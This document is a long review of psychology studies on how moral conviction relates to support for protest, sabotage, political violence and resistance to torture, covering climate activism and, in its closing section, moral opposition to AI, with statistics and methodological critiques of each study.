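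In *Collective action*, Zaal (2012) argues that moral convictions work like duties, so they should mainly motivate people with a prevention focus. Such people also tend to see an important goal as something they must achieve, so they may care less about how they achieve it.

Zaal and four colleagues tested this with 182 female students at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The students read that women earn about 7% less than men for the same work and get fewer chances of promotion. They then rated their moral conviction about gender equality and their support for lawful action, such as joining a campaign group, and for hostile action, such as sabotage inside organizations that discriminate. The table shows how much higher support was, on a nine-point scale, when conviction was one standard deviation higher.

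| Type of action | Women with a strong prevention focus | Women with a weak prevention focus |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | +0.54 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Hostile | +0.73 | +0.13 (not significant) |

In a second experiment, the researchers created the focus themselves by randomly assigning 151 women to write about either what they felt they ought to achieve at work or what they would ideally like to achieve. All the women could then sign a petition against discrimination, and 64% did. Each additional standard deviation of conviction roughly tripled the odds of signing among women who had written about duties, but conviction made no significant difference among those who had written about ideals.

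The experiment also measured how wrong the women thought hostile tactics were. Among women who had written about duties and had weak convictions about equality, support for the tactics fell by about one point for each standard deviation of moral objection. Among those with strong convictions, it fell by only 0.08 points, so they could regard sabotage as immoral and still support it. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for how important the women thought it was to fight discrimination, which makes attitude strength a less likely explanation.

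This is stronger evidence than the brain scans that conviction can override a moral objection, because the women reported both the objection and their support. But the comparison includes only the roughly 70 women who had written about duties, and the researchers did not assign conviction at random. Skitka's review cites this research to support its claim that people tolerate "nearly any means", yet conviction had no effect on support for hostile action among the women who had written about ideals.

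Supporting sabotage is also different from committing it. Zaal points out that people with a prevention focus often avoid risks, so they might not take part in actions they support. Zaal suspects they would take part if they saw no safe way to reach their goal, but the experiments did not test this.

### When the government crosses a moral line

Everyone in Zaal's experiments read about the same injustice, but Pauls, Shuman and colleagues (2022) varied its seriousness in *Does crossing a moral line justify collective means?*. In January 2017, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, they showed 163 Americans who had not voted for him one of two invented news stories. In one, Trump ordered all Muslims in the United States to register with the government. In the other, he ordered a registry of visa holders from countries with many terrorist attacks. As the researchers expected, participants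 rated the Muslim registry as a much clearer violation of their convictions about religious discrimination.

Participants then rated their willingness to take part in three kinds of action. Lawful action included demonstrations and petitions. Nonviolent rule-breaking included sit-ins to block offices and flooding a department with email to crash its servers. Violent action included throwing objects at politicians, breaking windows and joining a riot. The researchers stopped recruiting early because Trump issued a real ban on travel from several Muslim countries. They later repeated the experiment with about 190 people.

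| Willingness to take part, from 1 to 7 | Visa registry | Muslim registry |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lawful action | 3.60 | 4.58 |
| First experiment: nonviolent rule-breaking | 2.57 | 3.06 |
| First experiment: violent action | 1.52 | 1.74 (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lawful action | 3.53 | 4.72 |
| Second experiment: nonviolent rule-breaking | 2.51 | 3.22 |
| Second experiment: violent action | 1.30 | 1.45 (not significant) |

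Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, this is good evidence that a moral violation makes people more willing to break rules as well as to protest lawfully. Pauls and colleagues conclude that most participants would not use violence. The low average ratings support that, but the Muslim registry may have had a small effect on willingness to use violence that neither experiment was large enough to detect. The ratings rose slightly in both experiments, and combining the two results gives a p-value of about .06.

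Their "violent" scale also included spraying graffiti on government offices, which many people would not call violence. Workman's photographs showed assaults, so the word covered different acts in the two studies.

The third study used a real event, Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017. The researchers analyzed answers from 215 people who wanted action on climate change. People who felt more strongly that the withdrawal violated their moral convictions were much more willing to take lawful action (a standardized coefficient of .80) and more willing to break rules without violence (.40). They were also slightly more willing to use violence (.17, p = .03), but this link was no longer significant when the model also included their current moral conviction and how far they identified with other opponents of the withdrawal.

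Participants could also act during this study by signing a petition, writing to their senators, or donating part of a 50-cent bonus. Those who saw a greater moral violation did more. All of these options were lawful, and 53% of participants chose none of them.

In all three studies, moral conviction had almost no relationship with willingness to use violence. The correlations never exceeded 0.12, whether the researchers measured conviction months beforehand or during the study. In the first experiment, by comparison, conviction correlated at 0.53 with willingness to act lawfully and at 0.37 with willingness to break rules without violence. However, nearly everyone gave violence the lowest ratings, which leaves little variation for conviction to explain, and a sample of a few hundred ordinary people may include no one who would attack somebody.

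The second experiment also showed that moral conviction can change after a provocation. Participants who read about the Muslim registry rated their conviction about religious discrimination at 5.38 out of 7 two months before reading the story and 5.88 afterward. The other group's conviction did not change significantly. Researchers who first measure conviction after an outrage may therefore be measuring part of the reaction to it.

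### Activists who consider riots a form of protest

Surveys measure how many people reject violence, but not how those who accept it justify it to themselves. In *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, Ebbinghaus (2026) examined these justifications through interviews with 37 Black Lives Matter activists in Minneapolis and St. Paul, two years after the police killing of George Floyd. The riots that followed the killing damaged about 1,500 properties, at a cost of roughly $550 million, and at least two deaths were linked to the unrest. None of the activists had rioted. Ebbinghaus chose them because they considered riots legitimate, so the interviews can't show how common that view is among activists.

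Ebbinghaus describes three parts to their reasoning:

- **They classify riots as protest.** One organizer said that riots and protests "come out of the same womb". Activists also separated riots from ordinary crime, often by blaming the worst destruction on white supremacists from outside the city.
- **They justify riots morally.** They saw riots as a response to much greater violence by the state. Several had their own stories of police abuse.
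- **They argue that riots work.** One activist said that after riots, laws pass and police chiefs resign. Others thought that politicians listen to peaceful marchers only because a riot might follow.

These activists did not think the cause justified everything. Many were troubled by the damage to Black-owned shops, and one described handing out food to families who had lost their local stores. Blaming outsiders let them approve of the riots without defending that damage. But anonymous participants in the riots said that local Black residents had done most of the rioting.

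The activists also cared a good deal about results, even though expected success did not explain the link between conviction and activism in Morgan's studies. Belief that a tactic works may matter more when people have to defend a harmful one. However, the activists had little evidence that riots worked. They tended to credit riots with the prosecution of police officers without asking whether peaceful protests would have achieved the same. Ebbinghaus also cites research linking violent protests between 1960 and 1972 to hostile media coverage and a shift among white voters toward the Republicans.

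Ebbinghaus did not measure moral conviction or interview activists who rejected riots, so the interviews can't show that stronger conviction led the interviewed activists to accept riots. Their acceptance could have come from their experiences with the police or their friends' views.

### How wording changes support for political violence

Polls on political violence can give very different impressions of the same public. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) surveyed 1,115 adult U.S. citizens on April 27–30, days after a gunman opened fire outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner, which Trump was attending. The table includes the key wording of each question.

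| Question | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Is it appropriate "to threaten violence against political opponents"? | 4% |
| Can it be "justified for politicians to call for violence against their political enemies"? | 5% |
| Would you "ever personally resort to violence" to hold "the government or politicians accountable"? | 5% |
| Is it "ever justified for citizens to resort to violence" to hold "their government or politicians accountable"? | 13% |
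| Are there times when "physical violence" would be justified to "protect the country from radical extremists"? | 19% |
| Are there times when "taking up arms against the government" would be justified for the same purpose? | 23% |

A newspaper could use this one poll to report that 4% of Americans approve of political violence or that almost a quarter do. In 2022, the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues argued that surveys overstate support for political violence because the questions are often vague and some respondents pay little attention.

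The question about extremists can be read in different ways because it leaves out who would use the violence and against whom. One person may picture a mob beating a politician, and another may picture police officers stopping a bomber. Both can answer yes, but only the first has endorsed what most people mean by political violence. The words "are there times" also prompt people to think of extreme cases, such as extremists seizing control of the government. This may be why 11% said that assassinating political officials could be justified to protect the country from extremists, while only 4% thought it appropriate to threaten opponents.

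Inattentive respondents distort survey results most when few people hold the view being measured. YouGov's question about personally using violence had four answers: yes, no, not sure and prefer not to say. If one respondent in ten clicked at random, a quarter of them would choose yes, which would account for 2.5 percentage points of the yes share. That would be half of the 5% who said they would use violence themselves, but less than a fifth of the 13% who said that violence by citizens can be justified.

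Careless answers can also create a false link between moral conviction and support for violence. A respondent who clicks the rightmost button for every question will appear to hold strong convictions and to support violence. A few such respondents can produce a correlation in a survey where nearly everyone else rejects violence.

Pollsters can raise the total further by combining several questions. The Harvard Youth Poll (2025), conducted that fall, asked young Americans about five circumstances in which political violence might be acceptable. Overall, 39% accepted it in at least one. The most widely accepted circumstance was the government violating individual rights, at 28%. Between 10% and 12% accepted violence in each of the other four: fraudulent elections, someone promoting extremist beliefs, someone encouraging violence, and peaceful protests that fail to achieve their goals. Only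 10% accepted it in three or more of the five.

Because the total includes anyone who accepted violence on at least one question, each extra question gives a careless respondent another chance to be counted. If the five questions were yes-or-no, someone who clicked at random would be counted 97% of the time.

Polls can also miss support for violence. Some people may not want to admit they support it, and 6% of YouGov's respondents preferred not to say whether violence by citizens can be justified. Others may not count what they support as violence. One of the activists in Minneapolis objected to people calling Black Lives Matter activists violent. Someone who shares that view could approve of burning down a police station and still tell a pollster that violence is never justified.

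## Opposition to torture under group pressure

Most research on the moral mandate effect concerns outcomes that people want, such as a guilty verdict or legal abortion. But people can also be morally convinced that something, such as torture, must never be done. In a 2009 poll, 52% of Americans said torture was justified when interrogating suspected terrorists, so an opponent could easily be outnumbered among friends or colleagues. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, tested whether moral conviction helps outnumbered opponents stick to their view.

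The experiment, with 170 psychology students, went as follows:

1. Beforehand, students rated their position on "stress techniques" such as sleep deprivation, waterboarding and hanging detainees by ropes, from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). They also rated how far their position reflected their moral convictions, how certain and important it was, and how far it related to their religion.
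2. In the laboratory, an experimenter told each student that she would soon discuss torture face to face with four other students and help write a joint statement. First, they would introduce themselves by computer.
3. The other four students did not exist. About every ten seconds, the computer displayed another opinion from the group: strong support for torture, then moderate, slight and strong support. About half of the participants had an ally, because the third group member slightly opposed torture.
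4. The participant gave her opinion last, believing that the group could see it.
5. She then clicked a button that supposedly disconnected her from the group and gave her opinion again in private. The discussion never took place.

The researchers excluded seven students who suspected the group was not real. The other 163 had all opposed torture beforehand, with an average rating of −2.28. In front of the group, their average was −0.20, close to "uncertain", and in private it was −0.23. Eighty percent expressed less opposition to torture in front of the group than they had at the start, 17% did not change, and 2% expressed more.

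Students with stronger moral convictions moved less toward supporting torture. After controlling for certainty, importance, religious conviction and the presence of an ally, each extra point of moral conviction on a five-point scale was associated with 0.32 points less movement, both in front of the group (p = .03) and in private (p = .04). Moral conviction also predicted whether students still opposed torture. Religious conviction, however, was associated with slightly more movement toward the group's view.

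Moral conviction had only a small effect, however, explaining 2% of the variation in what students told the group. Based on these figures, a student with the highest possible conviction score, but otherwise average, would still have moved from −2.28 to about −0.6. Having one ally, even one who only slightly opposed torture, reduced the movement by 0.86 points, about as much as 2.7 extra points of conviction would.

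Some of the shift in students' answers may have had nothing to do with the group. The researchers selected students who opposed torture, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. No comparison group answered a second time without seeing other opinions. The ally's effect shows that at least part of the shift was social. Aramovich and colleagues take the private answers as a sign that students had changed their minds, but students gave those answers moments after the public ones and may just have wanted to be consistent.

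The researchers measured certainty and importance with one question each and conviction with two, which could have given conviction an advantage. They got equivalent results when they repeated the analysis with a single conviction question. Like most researchers in this field, they did not assign conviction at random. Choosing an answer on a screen is also much easier than refusing an order to torture someone.

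### Speaking out against a majority

Earlier experiments in Australia used a weaker form of pressure. In *On being loud and proud*, Hornsey, Majkut and colleagues (2003) told some students at the University of Queensland that about 85% of their peers agreed with them, and told others that about 85% disagreed. The first experiment included 205 supporters of legal recognition for gay couples, and the second included 110 supporters of a government apology to Aborigines.

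Participants then rated their willingness to act on their views. Private actions included voting and signing a petition. In the first experiment, the public actions were attending a rally, handing out leaflets or signing a letter to the editor. In the second, they were disagreeing with another student on a bus or in class. The table shows how the majority's support affected willingness, in standardized coefficients. A positive number means people were more willing to act when most students agreed with them, and a negative number means they were more willing when most disagreed.

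| Action | Weak moral conviction | Strong moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Gay couples: private | .20 | −.08 (not significant) |
| Gay couples: public | .08 (not significant) | −.16 (p = .085) |
| Apology: private | .25 | −.04 (not significant) |
| Apology: public | .12 (not significant) | −.23 (p = .082) |

In private, only people with weak convictions went along with the majority. In public, people with strong convictions seemed more willing to act when they were outnumbered. Neither result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance on its own, but combining them gives a p-value of about .01.

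In 2007, Hornsey and two other colleagues tested whether people would act on such intentions. One experiment included 100 supporters of the apology, and the other included 169 supporters of legal voluntary euthanasia. Participants wrote down their opinions and then rated how willing they were to have an excerpt published in a student newspaper under their full names. In both experiments, about two-thirds had little desire to be published. People with stronger convictions were more willing, but being outnumbered did not increase their willingness. In the euthanasia experiment, strongly convinced people who expected the law to change were less willing to be published if they thought most Queenslanders disagreed with them.

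Both papers support the claim that people with stronger convictions are generally more willing to put their names to their views. Skitka and colleagues cite them for a stronger claim, that people uphold their moral views even when their dissent is "explicitly public and behavioral". This goes too far, because the 2003 paper measured only intentions, and in the 2007 paper some of the most convinced people held back when they were in the minority.

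### Convictions about ends and convictions about means

A moral conviction can be about an end, such as the belief that a murderer must die, or about a means, such as the belief that torture is wrong whatever it would achieve. Either kind can make people less willing to defer to authorities and peers, which Skitka calls authority independence. But someone with the first conviction may excuse a vigilante who shoots the murderer, while someone with the second may uphold the ban on torture when everyone around her wants to drop it.

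One person can hold both kinds of conviction. Suppose Nora, an army interrogator, believes that the government must prevent bombings of civilians and that torture is never acceptable. She would score 5 out of 5 for moral conviction on both issues. Her commander orders her to waterboard a prisoner who may know where a bomb is. A researcher who had asked her only about bombings might expect her to obey, and one who had asked only about torture would expect her to refuse. Neither researcher could tell from her score what she would actually do.

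Nora's decision may depend on whether she believes torture works. If she thinks it produces only false confessions, her two convictions don't conflict, and she can refuse without giving up a chance to find the bomb. Studies in *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action* found that people explained their views on torture more by whether it works than by whether it is inherently wrong. Believing that torture works also strongly predicted support for it, even when the studies controlled for personal traits known to affect that support. Many Americans probably do face this conflict, since most respondents in the two survey experiments in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) did not accept the argument that torture doesn't work.

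Nora could also come to see the prisoner in a way that weakens her objection. Giner-Sorolla, Leidner and Castano (2011) reviewed research on how people overcome moral doubts about killing. People may see victims as animals or objects, or as agents of evil whom they have a duty to destroy. The second view is especially dangerous for someone like Nora because it turns the act she considered forbidden into one she feels obliged to carry out.

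Zaal's experiment on discrimination against women comes closest to measuring both kinds of conviction. Among women who had just written about their duties, those with strong convictions about equality supported sabotage and other hostile tactics almost regardless of how wrong they thought those tactics were. But thinking sabotage wrong is weaker than believing that nobody may ever commit it, and the women only had to say what they supported, not act on it. None of these studies shows which conviction prevails when a person holds both as absolutes.

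This gap matters for the claim that moral conviction corrupts people, because researchers who measure only convictions about a cause will tend to find cases in which conviction loosens rules and miss convictions that could hold people back. In the experiments by Pauls and colleagues, for instance, people with strong convictions about religious discrimination were more willing to protest and block offices but hardly more willing to use violence. Many of them may have had an equally strong conviction against violence, but the researchers did not ask. Some groups that protest against AI development have rules of non-violence, and a member who holds such a rule as a moral conviction may react differently from one who follows it only for good publicity.

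The torture experiment included too few supporters of torture to analyze, so it does not show that conviction generally favors restraint. If conviction makes people resist a majority whatever their position, a morally convinced supporter of torture should be just as hard to sway in a group that opposes torture.

### Moral courage and moral extremism

Skitka argues that moral courage and moral extremism share some psychological roots. On this view, a person who refuses to join in an abuse and a person who commits one for a cause may both feel bound by their own sense of right and wrong, regardless of the law or what other people say.

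*Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (2023) defines moral courage as protecting a moral norm against someone who violates it, despite a risk to oneself. It is fairly uncommon even in daily life. Participants reported 1,965 norm violations by others and intervened in 32% of them. Baumert and colleagues found that people were more likely to intervene if they felt able to do something about the violation. People who tended to make excuses for wrongdoing felt less responsible and intervened less.

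Anger may be one of the shared causes. *Personality Characteristics of Morally Courageous Individuals* compared 54 winners of German and Austrian awards for moral courage, and 48 people who nominated themselves as morally courageous, with a reference group of similar age and background. Anna Baumert told Washington Monthly (2025) that the award winners stood out as more prone to anger. According to the magazine, anger can lead a person to defend someone from a bully or to become one, so Baumert thinks people also need tools for making such situations better rather than worse. Julia Sasse, a psychologist who studies moral courage, likewise suggests that anger can push people to stand up for their beliefs. In Mullen and Skitka's studies, anger also helped explain why people called a procedure unfair after a result that offended their convictions.

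The comparison with award winners cannot show that courage and extremism have the same cause. The winners had already acted and received public praise, which may have changed how they saw themselves. Award committees also choose people whose causes they approve of, so the study provides little evidence about angry people who acted just as boldly for a bad cause. According to Social Science Space's *Why do some stand and others sit when facing a moral challenge* (2020), the traits that help people resist social pressure are "totally agnostic" about the cause. They could help someone who alone opposes abortion in a liberal family or supports abortion rights in a conservative one.

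Integrity is therefore hard to define by how strongly people feel or how much they risk. The father who shot Smith in Skitka and Houston's story also risked prison for what he thought was right. Nora's refusal to waterboard the prisoner differs from the shooting because she declines to hurt someone, while the father kills a man no court has convicted. The same distinction applies to participants in Milgram's experiments who refused to continue giving what they believed were electric shocks. They disobeyed an authority to stop harming another person.

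Consistency is another useful test. Nora is probably protecting a rule against torture if she would refuse the order from a president she voted for as well as from one she despises. If she would refuse only the second, she may be using the rule against her opponents. Aramovich and colleagues did not test this, because they asked about torture without varying who ordered it or whose cause it served.

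Refusing to take part can also harm people. A county clerk who believes same-sex marriage is wrong may refuse to issue licenses that couples are legally entitled to, whichever party is in power. She may be as sincere and consistent as Nora, and would get the same score for moral conviction. Whether her refusal is justified depends on what she owes the couples, which researchers cannot determine by measuring her conviction.

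## Law-breaking to stop climate change

Some climate activists, like some opponents of AI, hold a moral conviction and also believe that a catastrophe is coming. An activist might defend breaking the law to stop climate change by arguing that a catastrophe is likely, that people have a moral duty to prevent it, and that lawful routes such as voting and marching have failed.

A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. A farmer may expect droughts to ruin her region but think preventing them is the government's job, not hers. Her son may feel a duty to prevent them and trust parliament to act. Their neighbor may think that oil companies control parliament but doubt that the droughts will be very bad. A survey that measures only one of these beliefs can't show what the other two contribute to the acceptance of law-breaking.

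### Open disobedience, covert damage and violence

Civil disobedience is open, non-violent law-breaking by people who accept arrest. Members of Last Generation, a German climate group, glue themselves to roads, where the police can easily find them. In *Social identification in collective climate activism*, Furlong and Vignoles (2021) studied current or potential activists in Extinction Rebellion, a similar British group. They found that moral conviction is linked to taking part through anger and identification with the group. In-Mind reports that Last Generation's members justify their protests by the need to protect future generations, but also support democracy and reject violence against people. Someone who blocks a road and waits for the police breaks a law without denying the state's right to enforce it.

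People who commit covert damage try to avoid being caught. In September 2026, police found explosives near two electricity substations in Germany, after other attacks on the power grid. A 48-year-old man claimed responsibility, and the authorities suspected "climate extremism" (The Straits Times, *Explosives found at two more electricity substations in Germany*, 2026). Police arrested a suspect on September 8, and the interior minister described the attacks as apparent "climate terrorism" by one person (Cochino, *Poliția germană a reținut un suspect după atacurile asupra rețelei electrice*, 2026). Sabotage is not civil disobedience if the saboteur hides from the police, even after claiming responsibility. Explosives and blackouts can also hurt people, even if the saboteur wants only to damage equipment.

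### A year-long survey in Australia

Matthew Hornsey, who led the earlier experiments on outnumbered students, has since studied who intends to break the law for the climate. For *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026), Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues surveyed members of an Australian online panel in June 2023 and twice more over the next year. They analyzed answers from 1,427 people who said they supported action on climate change, only 599 of whom completed the third survey.

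Participants rated statements about their intentions from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7. Six statements concerned radical action, which included breaking the law, using violence, and donating to or otherwise supporting organizations that do so. Others concerned conventional action, which was mostly lawful but included joining a sit-in.

On average, participants scored 3.16 for conventional action and 1.62 for radical action. About a quarter (25.3%) scored above the midpoint for conventional action, but only 3.9% (56 people) did so for radical action. Nearly half (45.9%) strongly disagreed with all six radical statements. The radical action score combines violence with milder acts, so the 3.9% is not the share of people willing to use violence.

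The researchers then tested 19 possible predictors together. In the table, a coefficient of 0.20 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on a predictor, but the same on the others, scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on intentions. The row for gender compares women with men.

| Predictor | Conventional action | Radical action |
|---|---|---|
| Collective victimhood | 0.28 | 0.30 |
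| Moral conviction | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Identification with other supporters | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Belief that supporters can succeed together | 0.17 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Anger about the climate debate | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Belief in human-caused climate change | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Belief that powerful interests control government | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Empathy for opponents | 0.11 | 0.08 |
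| Favorable view of opponents | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| Belief that other supporters are hostile to opponents | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Political conservatism | −0.10 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Age | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Being a woman | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Education | 0.09 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Conscientiousness | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Agreeableness | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.07 |
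| Extraversion | 0.08 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Openness to experience | 0.09 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

Collective victimhood, the belief that supporters of climate action have suffered more than its opponents, was the strongest predictor of radical intentions. This may be because people who feel wronged become more willing to break the law, but people who already favor law-breaking may also describe their side as victims to justify it.

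Being younger, less conscientious and more inclined to see one's side as victims predicted radical and conventional intentions by similar amounts, although the paper's title suggests that youth, personality and victimhood set radical intentions apart. The two kinds of intention differed more clearly in how well they were predicted by moral conviction, identification, political conservatism, belief in the movement's success and belief in climate change. All of these except belief in climate change predicted conventional intentions better than radical ones.

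### What moral conviction added

Moral conviction was a weak predictor of radical intentions. A person one standard deviation higher in conviction scored about 0.06 points higher on the seven-point radical scale and about 0.27 points higher on the conventional scale. Victimhood had a coefficient of 0.30 for radical intentions in the same data, so the low ratings for radical action do not fully explain the weak result for conviction.

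The comparison may still understate the role of conviction. If conviction makes people angry and the anger draws them into a movement, as Furlong and Vignoles suggest, then controlling for anger and identification removes part of conviction's effect. Without any controls, the 56 people who scored above the midpoint for radical action averaged 5.28 out of 7 for moral conviction and the others averaged 4.83, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

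Hornsey and colleagues think the results might differ among committed activists. They cite Furlong and Vignoles's survey of 203 current or potential Extinction Rebellion activists as evidence that conviction predicts radical action in organized groups. But that survey was about participation in the group's collective action, which can include lawful protest as well as roadblocks.

The Australian survey also gives some reason to think that action strengthens conviction. When people's intentions to take conventional action rose, their moral conviction tended to rise later, along with their anger and sense of victimhood. Increases in conviction did not predict later increases in intentions to take either conventional or radical action. The survey found no significant relationships over time in either direction for radical intentions, but these were so low and changed so little that it could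 easily have missed one.

### Careless answers and belief in climate change

Surprisingly, radical intentions were higher among people who were less sure that humans are changing the climate, although nearly everyone in the sample believed this to some degree. The 56 people with high radical scores averaged 5.50 out of 7 for this belief, compared with 6.14 for the others.

Careless answers, which also distort polls on political violence, could explain part of this. Someone who always clicks 5 out of 7 will appear willing to break the law, but less sure about climate change than most supporters. The averages of the 56 fit this pattern fairly well. Their averages on belief, conviction, identification, collective efficacy, hostility among supporters, control of government and victimhood all fell between 5.0 and 5.6, while the others' ranged from 4.0 to 6.1. If 20 of the 1,427 participants had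 answered this way, they would make up more than a third of the 56.

The researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks or finished in under five minutes. They also argue that measurement error is unlikely, because belief and political ideology were related to conventional intentions in predictable ways. But belief did not significantly predict conventional intentions in the regression.

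A survey in *Support for Pro-Climate and Ecofascist Extremism* (Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen, 2024) linked support for extreme pro-climate action to both left-wing and right-wing ideology. Hornsey and colleagues report that among 293 White Britons in the survey, those who thought climate change was a hoax were more likely to think it justifiable to sabotage infrastructure or hurt the leaders of polluting industries. Some of them may tolerate violence whatever the cause.

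### Expecting a catastrophe

Hornsey and colleagues asked respondents whether climate change is real and caused by humans, but not how bad it will be. Their survey did not measure perceived threat, because a person can be certain that humans are causing climate change and still expect only mild harm.

*The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren, 2024) reports four studies with 1,027 people in Germany, mostly students. In the second, 298 participants rated how likely the climate crisis was to cause the extinction of species and to harm people's lives in the coming years. They also rated their willingness to take non-confrontational action, such as joining a demonstration, and confrontational action, such as blocking factories or damaging property. Those who thought these harms more likely were more willing to take non-confrontational action (a standardized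 coefficient of 0.26). The link with confrontational action was weaker and not statistically significant (0.09, p = .07).

The researchers tried to change these expectations with invented news articles. In one experiment, readers of an alarming article rated the danger at 3.93 out of 5, and readers of a reassuring one rated it at 3.87. A second experiment varied how soon the destruction would come, and it didn't change expectations significantly either. The studies therefore don't test whether expecting a catastrophe causes people to break the law. The questions about danger were also mild, since someone can expect species to die out without expecting humanity to do so.

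Thinking about the distant future does not seem to be enough to lead people to radical action either. Pittaway, Fielding and Louis (2024), in *Pathways to conventional and radical climate action*, studied two Australian samples of 967 and 953 people. Those who paid more attention to future consequences were more likely to intend to take conventional action, but this attention was only indirectly related to radical intentions.

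### Feeling a duty to prevent it

People can believe that inaction on climate change is wrong without feeling obliged to do something about it themselves. *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)* separates moral conviction from moral obligation because two people may find a value equally essential while only one feels bound to act on it. Hornsey and colleagues measured conviction, so their small coefficient for radical action doesn't show how much a felt duty to act would add.

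Herbert and Pourhasanzade (2026), in *Do Radical Ideas Lead to Support for Radical Actions?*, asked 1,163 British adults how much they supported three statements. One was "Ultimately, protecting future generations is more important than obeying the law". The other two defended direct action when governments will not listen, and breaking laws that ignore environmental realities. Average support was above the midpoint of the scale, whereas 3.9% of the Australian supporters had high radical intentions. The surveys covered different countries and populations, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, because people can agree that future generations matter more than the law without planning to break the law themselves.

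Moral arguments may increase support for radical action. Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) describes research by Lucy Bird and colleagues on how more than 580 Australian adults responded to a controversial mine in Queensland and, separately, to an animal welfare issue. The researchers found that consensus increased commitment to radical action to protect the environment, and so did presenting nature as valuable in itself, though valuing nature in this way is not the same as having a moral conviction.

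### Believing that lawful routes have failed

If people break the law because they have given up on lawful politics, those who distrust the government most should be the most willing to break it. Hornsey and colleagues measured one form of distrust, the belief that powerful interests control government, and found that it added almost nothing (0.01) to the prediction of this willingness. They did not measure general trust in government.

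Contrary to what this explanation predicts, Herbert and Pourhasanzade found that British adults who felt more able to influence their local government expressed more support for law-breaking protest (0.15, after controls). They suggest that such protest may come from hope rather than despair. However, only two of their five questions about government were about whether it gives people a say or listens to them. The other three were about people's own knowledge, skills and confidence, and confident people may be more willing to support any kind of protest.

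Other studies link radical action to despair. *'We despair'* (Bird, Thomas and Wenzel, 2024) surveyed 866 people in three studies, two on racial inequality and one on climate change. Political despair went with seeing a situation as both wrong and impossible to change, and people who felt it were more likely to support both conventional and radical action. *When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) followed 871 people after Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires and found more evidence that climate action led to despair than the reverse.

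Experiments provide a better test of cause. In *A fight against all odds*, researchers gave 443 people in Britain invented news articles about whether climate protests work and how harshly the state punishes protesters. The articles changed what people believed about both but had no direct effect on their intentions to take lawful or radical action. *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* (Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues, 2022) combined nine experiments with 1,663 people in total. Reactions to a single failed protest were mixed and partly contradictory, and the title's claim about radical tactics rests partly on computer simulations of repeated failure.

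None of these studies shows whether people who break the law believe every lawful route has failed. An activist may think oil companies control the government and still expect to win in court.

### Activists who have faced punishment

Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed people much closer to organized law-breaking. They invited 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list and analyzed 1,375 responses, less than 1% of the number invited. The respondents' median age was 63, and 13% had been arrested and 1% jailed.

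The researchers asked about rule-breaking such as roadblocks and occupations of public buildings, but not about violence. Experience of surveillance, arrest, fines or jail was the strongest predictor of intending to break rules (0.30). Contempt also predicted such intentions (0.12), while fear predicted weaker ones (−0.10). Environmental concern and the belief that the movement could achieve its political aims made no significant difference. Moral conviction was not among the predictors.

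Punishment may make activists more defiant or less afraid of being punished again. But people who often block roads are also more likely to get arrested, and the researchers controlled for how often participants had attended past events, not how often they had broken the law. Uysal and colleagues also found that Germans who expected arrest or police violence were more willing to take confrontational action. But in two experiments, reading invented articles that raised this expectation did not change participants' willingness.

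Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues note that some British climate activists have turned to covert action to avoid punishment. The survey did not measure willingness to act covertly, so it can't show whether activists jailed for sitting in a road become more likely to cut a pipeline at night.

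## Moral opposition to AI and what it predicts

The climate surveys asked people how far they would go for a cause they already supported. Research on moral opposition to AI has mostly been limited to asking which uses of AI people object to and whether anything would change their minds.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and four colleagues test whether objections to AI are moral or practical. They count moral language in news headlines, run three surveys of Americans, and later give participants a task in which they can use or avoid AI.

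### How many people oppose AI on principle

The headlines came from a large collection of American media texts published between 2018 and 2024. *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, a Marginal Revolution post that reprints Inzlicht's summary of the research, gives their number as 69,890. Headlines about AI used moral language slightly more than headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, which have faced moral opposition for decades. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But journalists write headlines, so the results show how the media discussed AI rather than what the public thought of it.

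In the surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents were consequence insensitive, meaning they would still oppose the use if it proved safe and beneficial. Most also said that the use would be as wrong on a small scale as on a large one, and that it would be wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

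Even if most opponents of an AI use are consequence insensitive, they can still be a small part of the public. If just over half of opponents were consequence insensitive, that group would make up about 22% of all participants for the most opposed use and about 3% for the least opposed. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three (art, companionship and legal AI) of the four uses it covered.

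Other polling also suggests that strong moral opposition is a minority view. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports an early 2025 survey that asked 1,000 adults to rate AI from 1 ("extremely immoral") to 7 ("extremely moral"). On this scale, 36% placed AI on the immoral side, 25% placed it on the moral side and 39% chose the middle. About half of the 36% chose the mildest answer on the immoral side, and only 8% of all respondents chose "extremely immoral". The middle answer could mean either that AI has good and bad uses in equal measure or that it isn't a moral matter at all.

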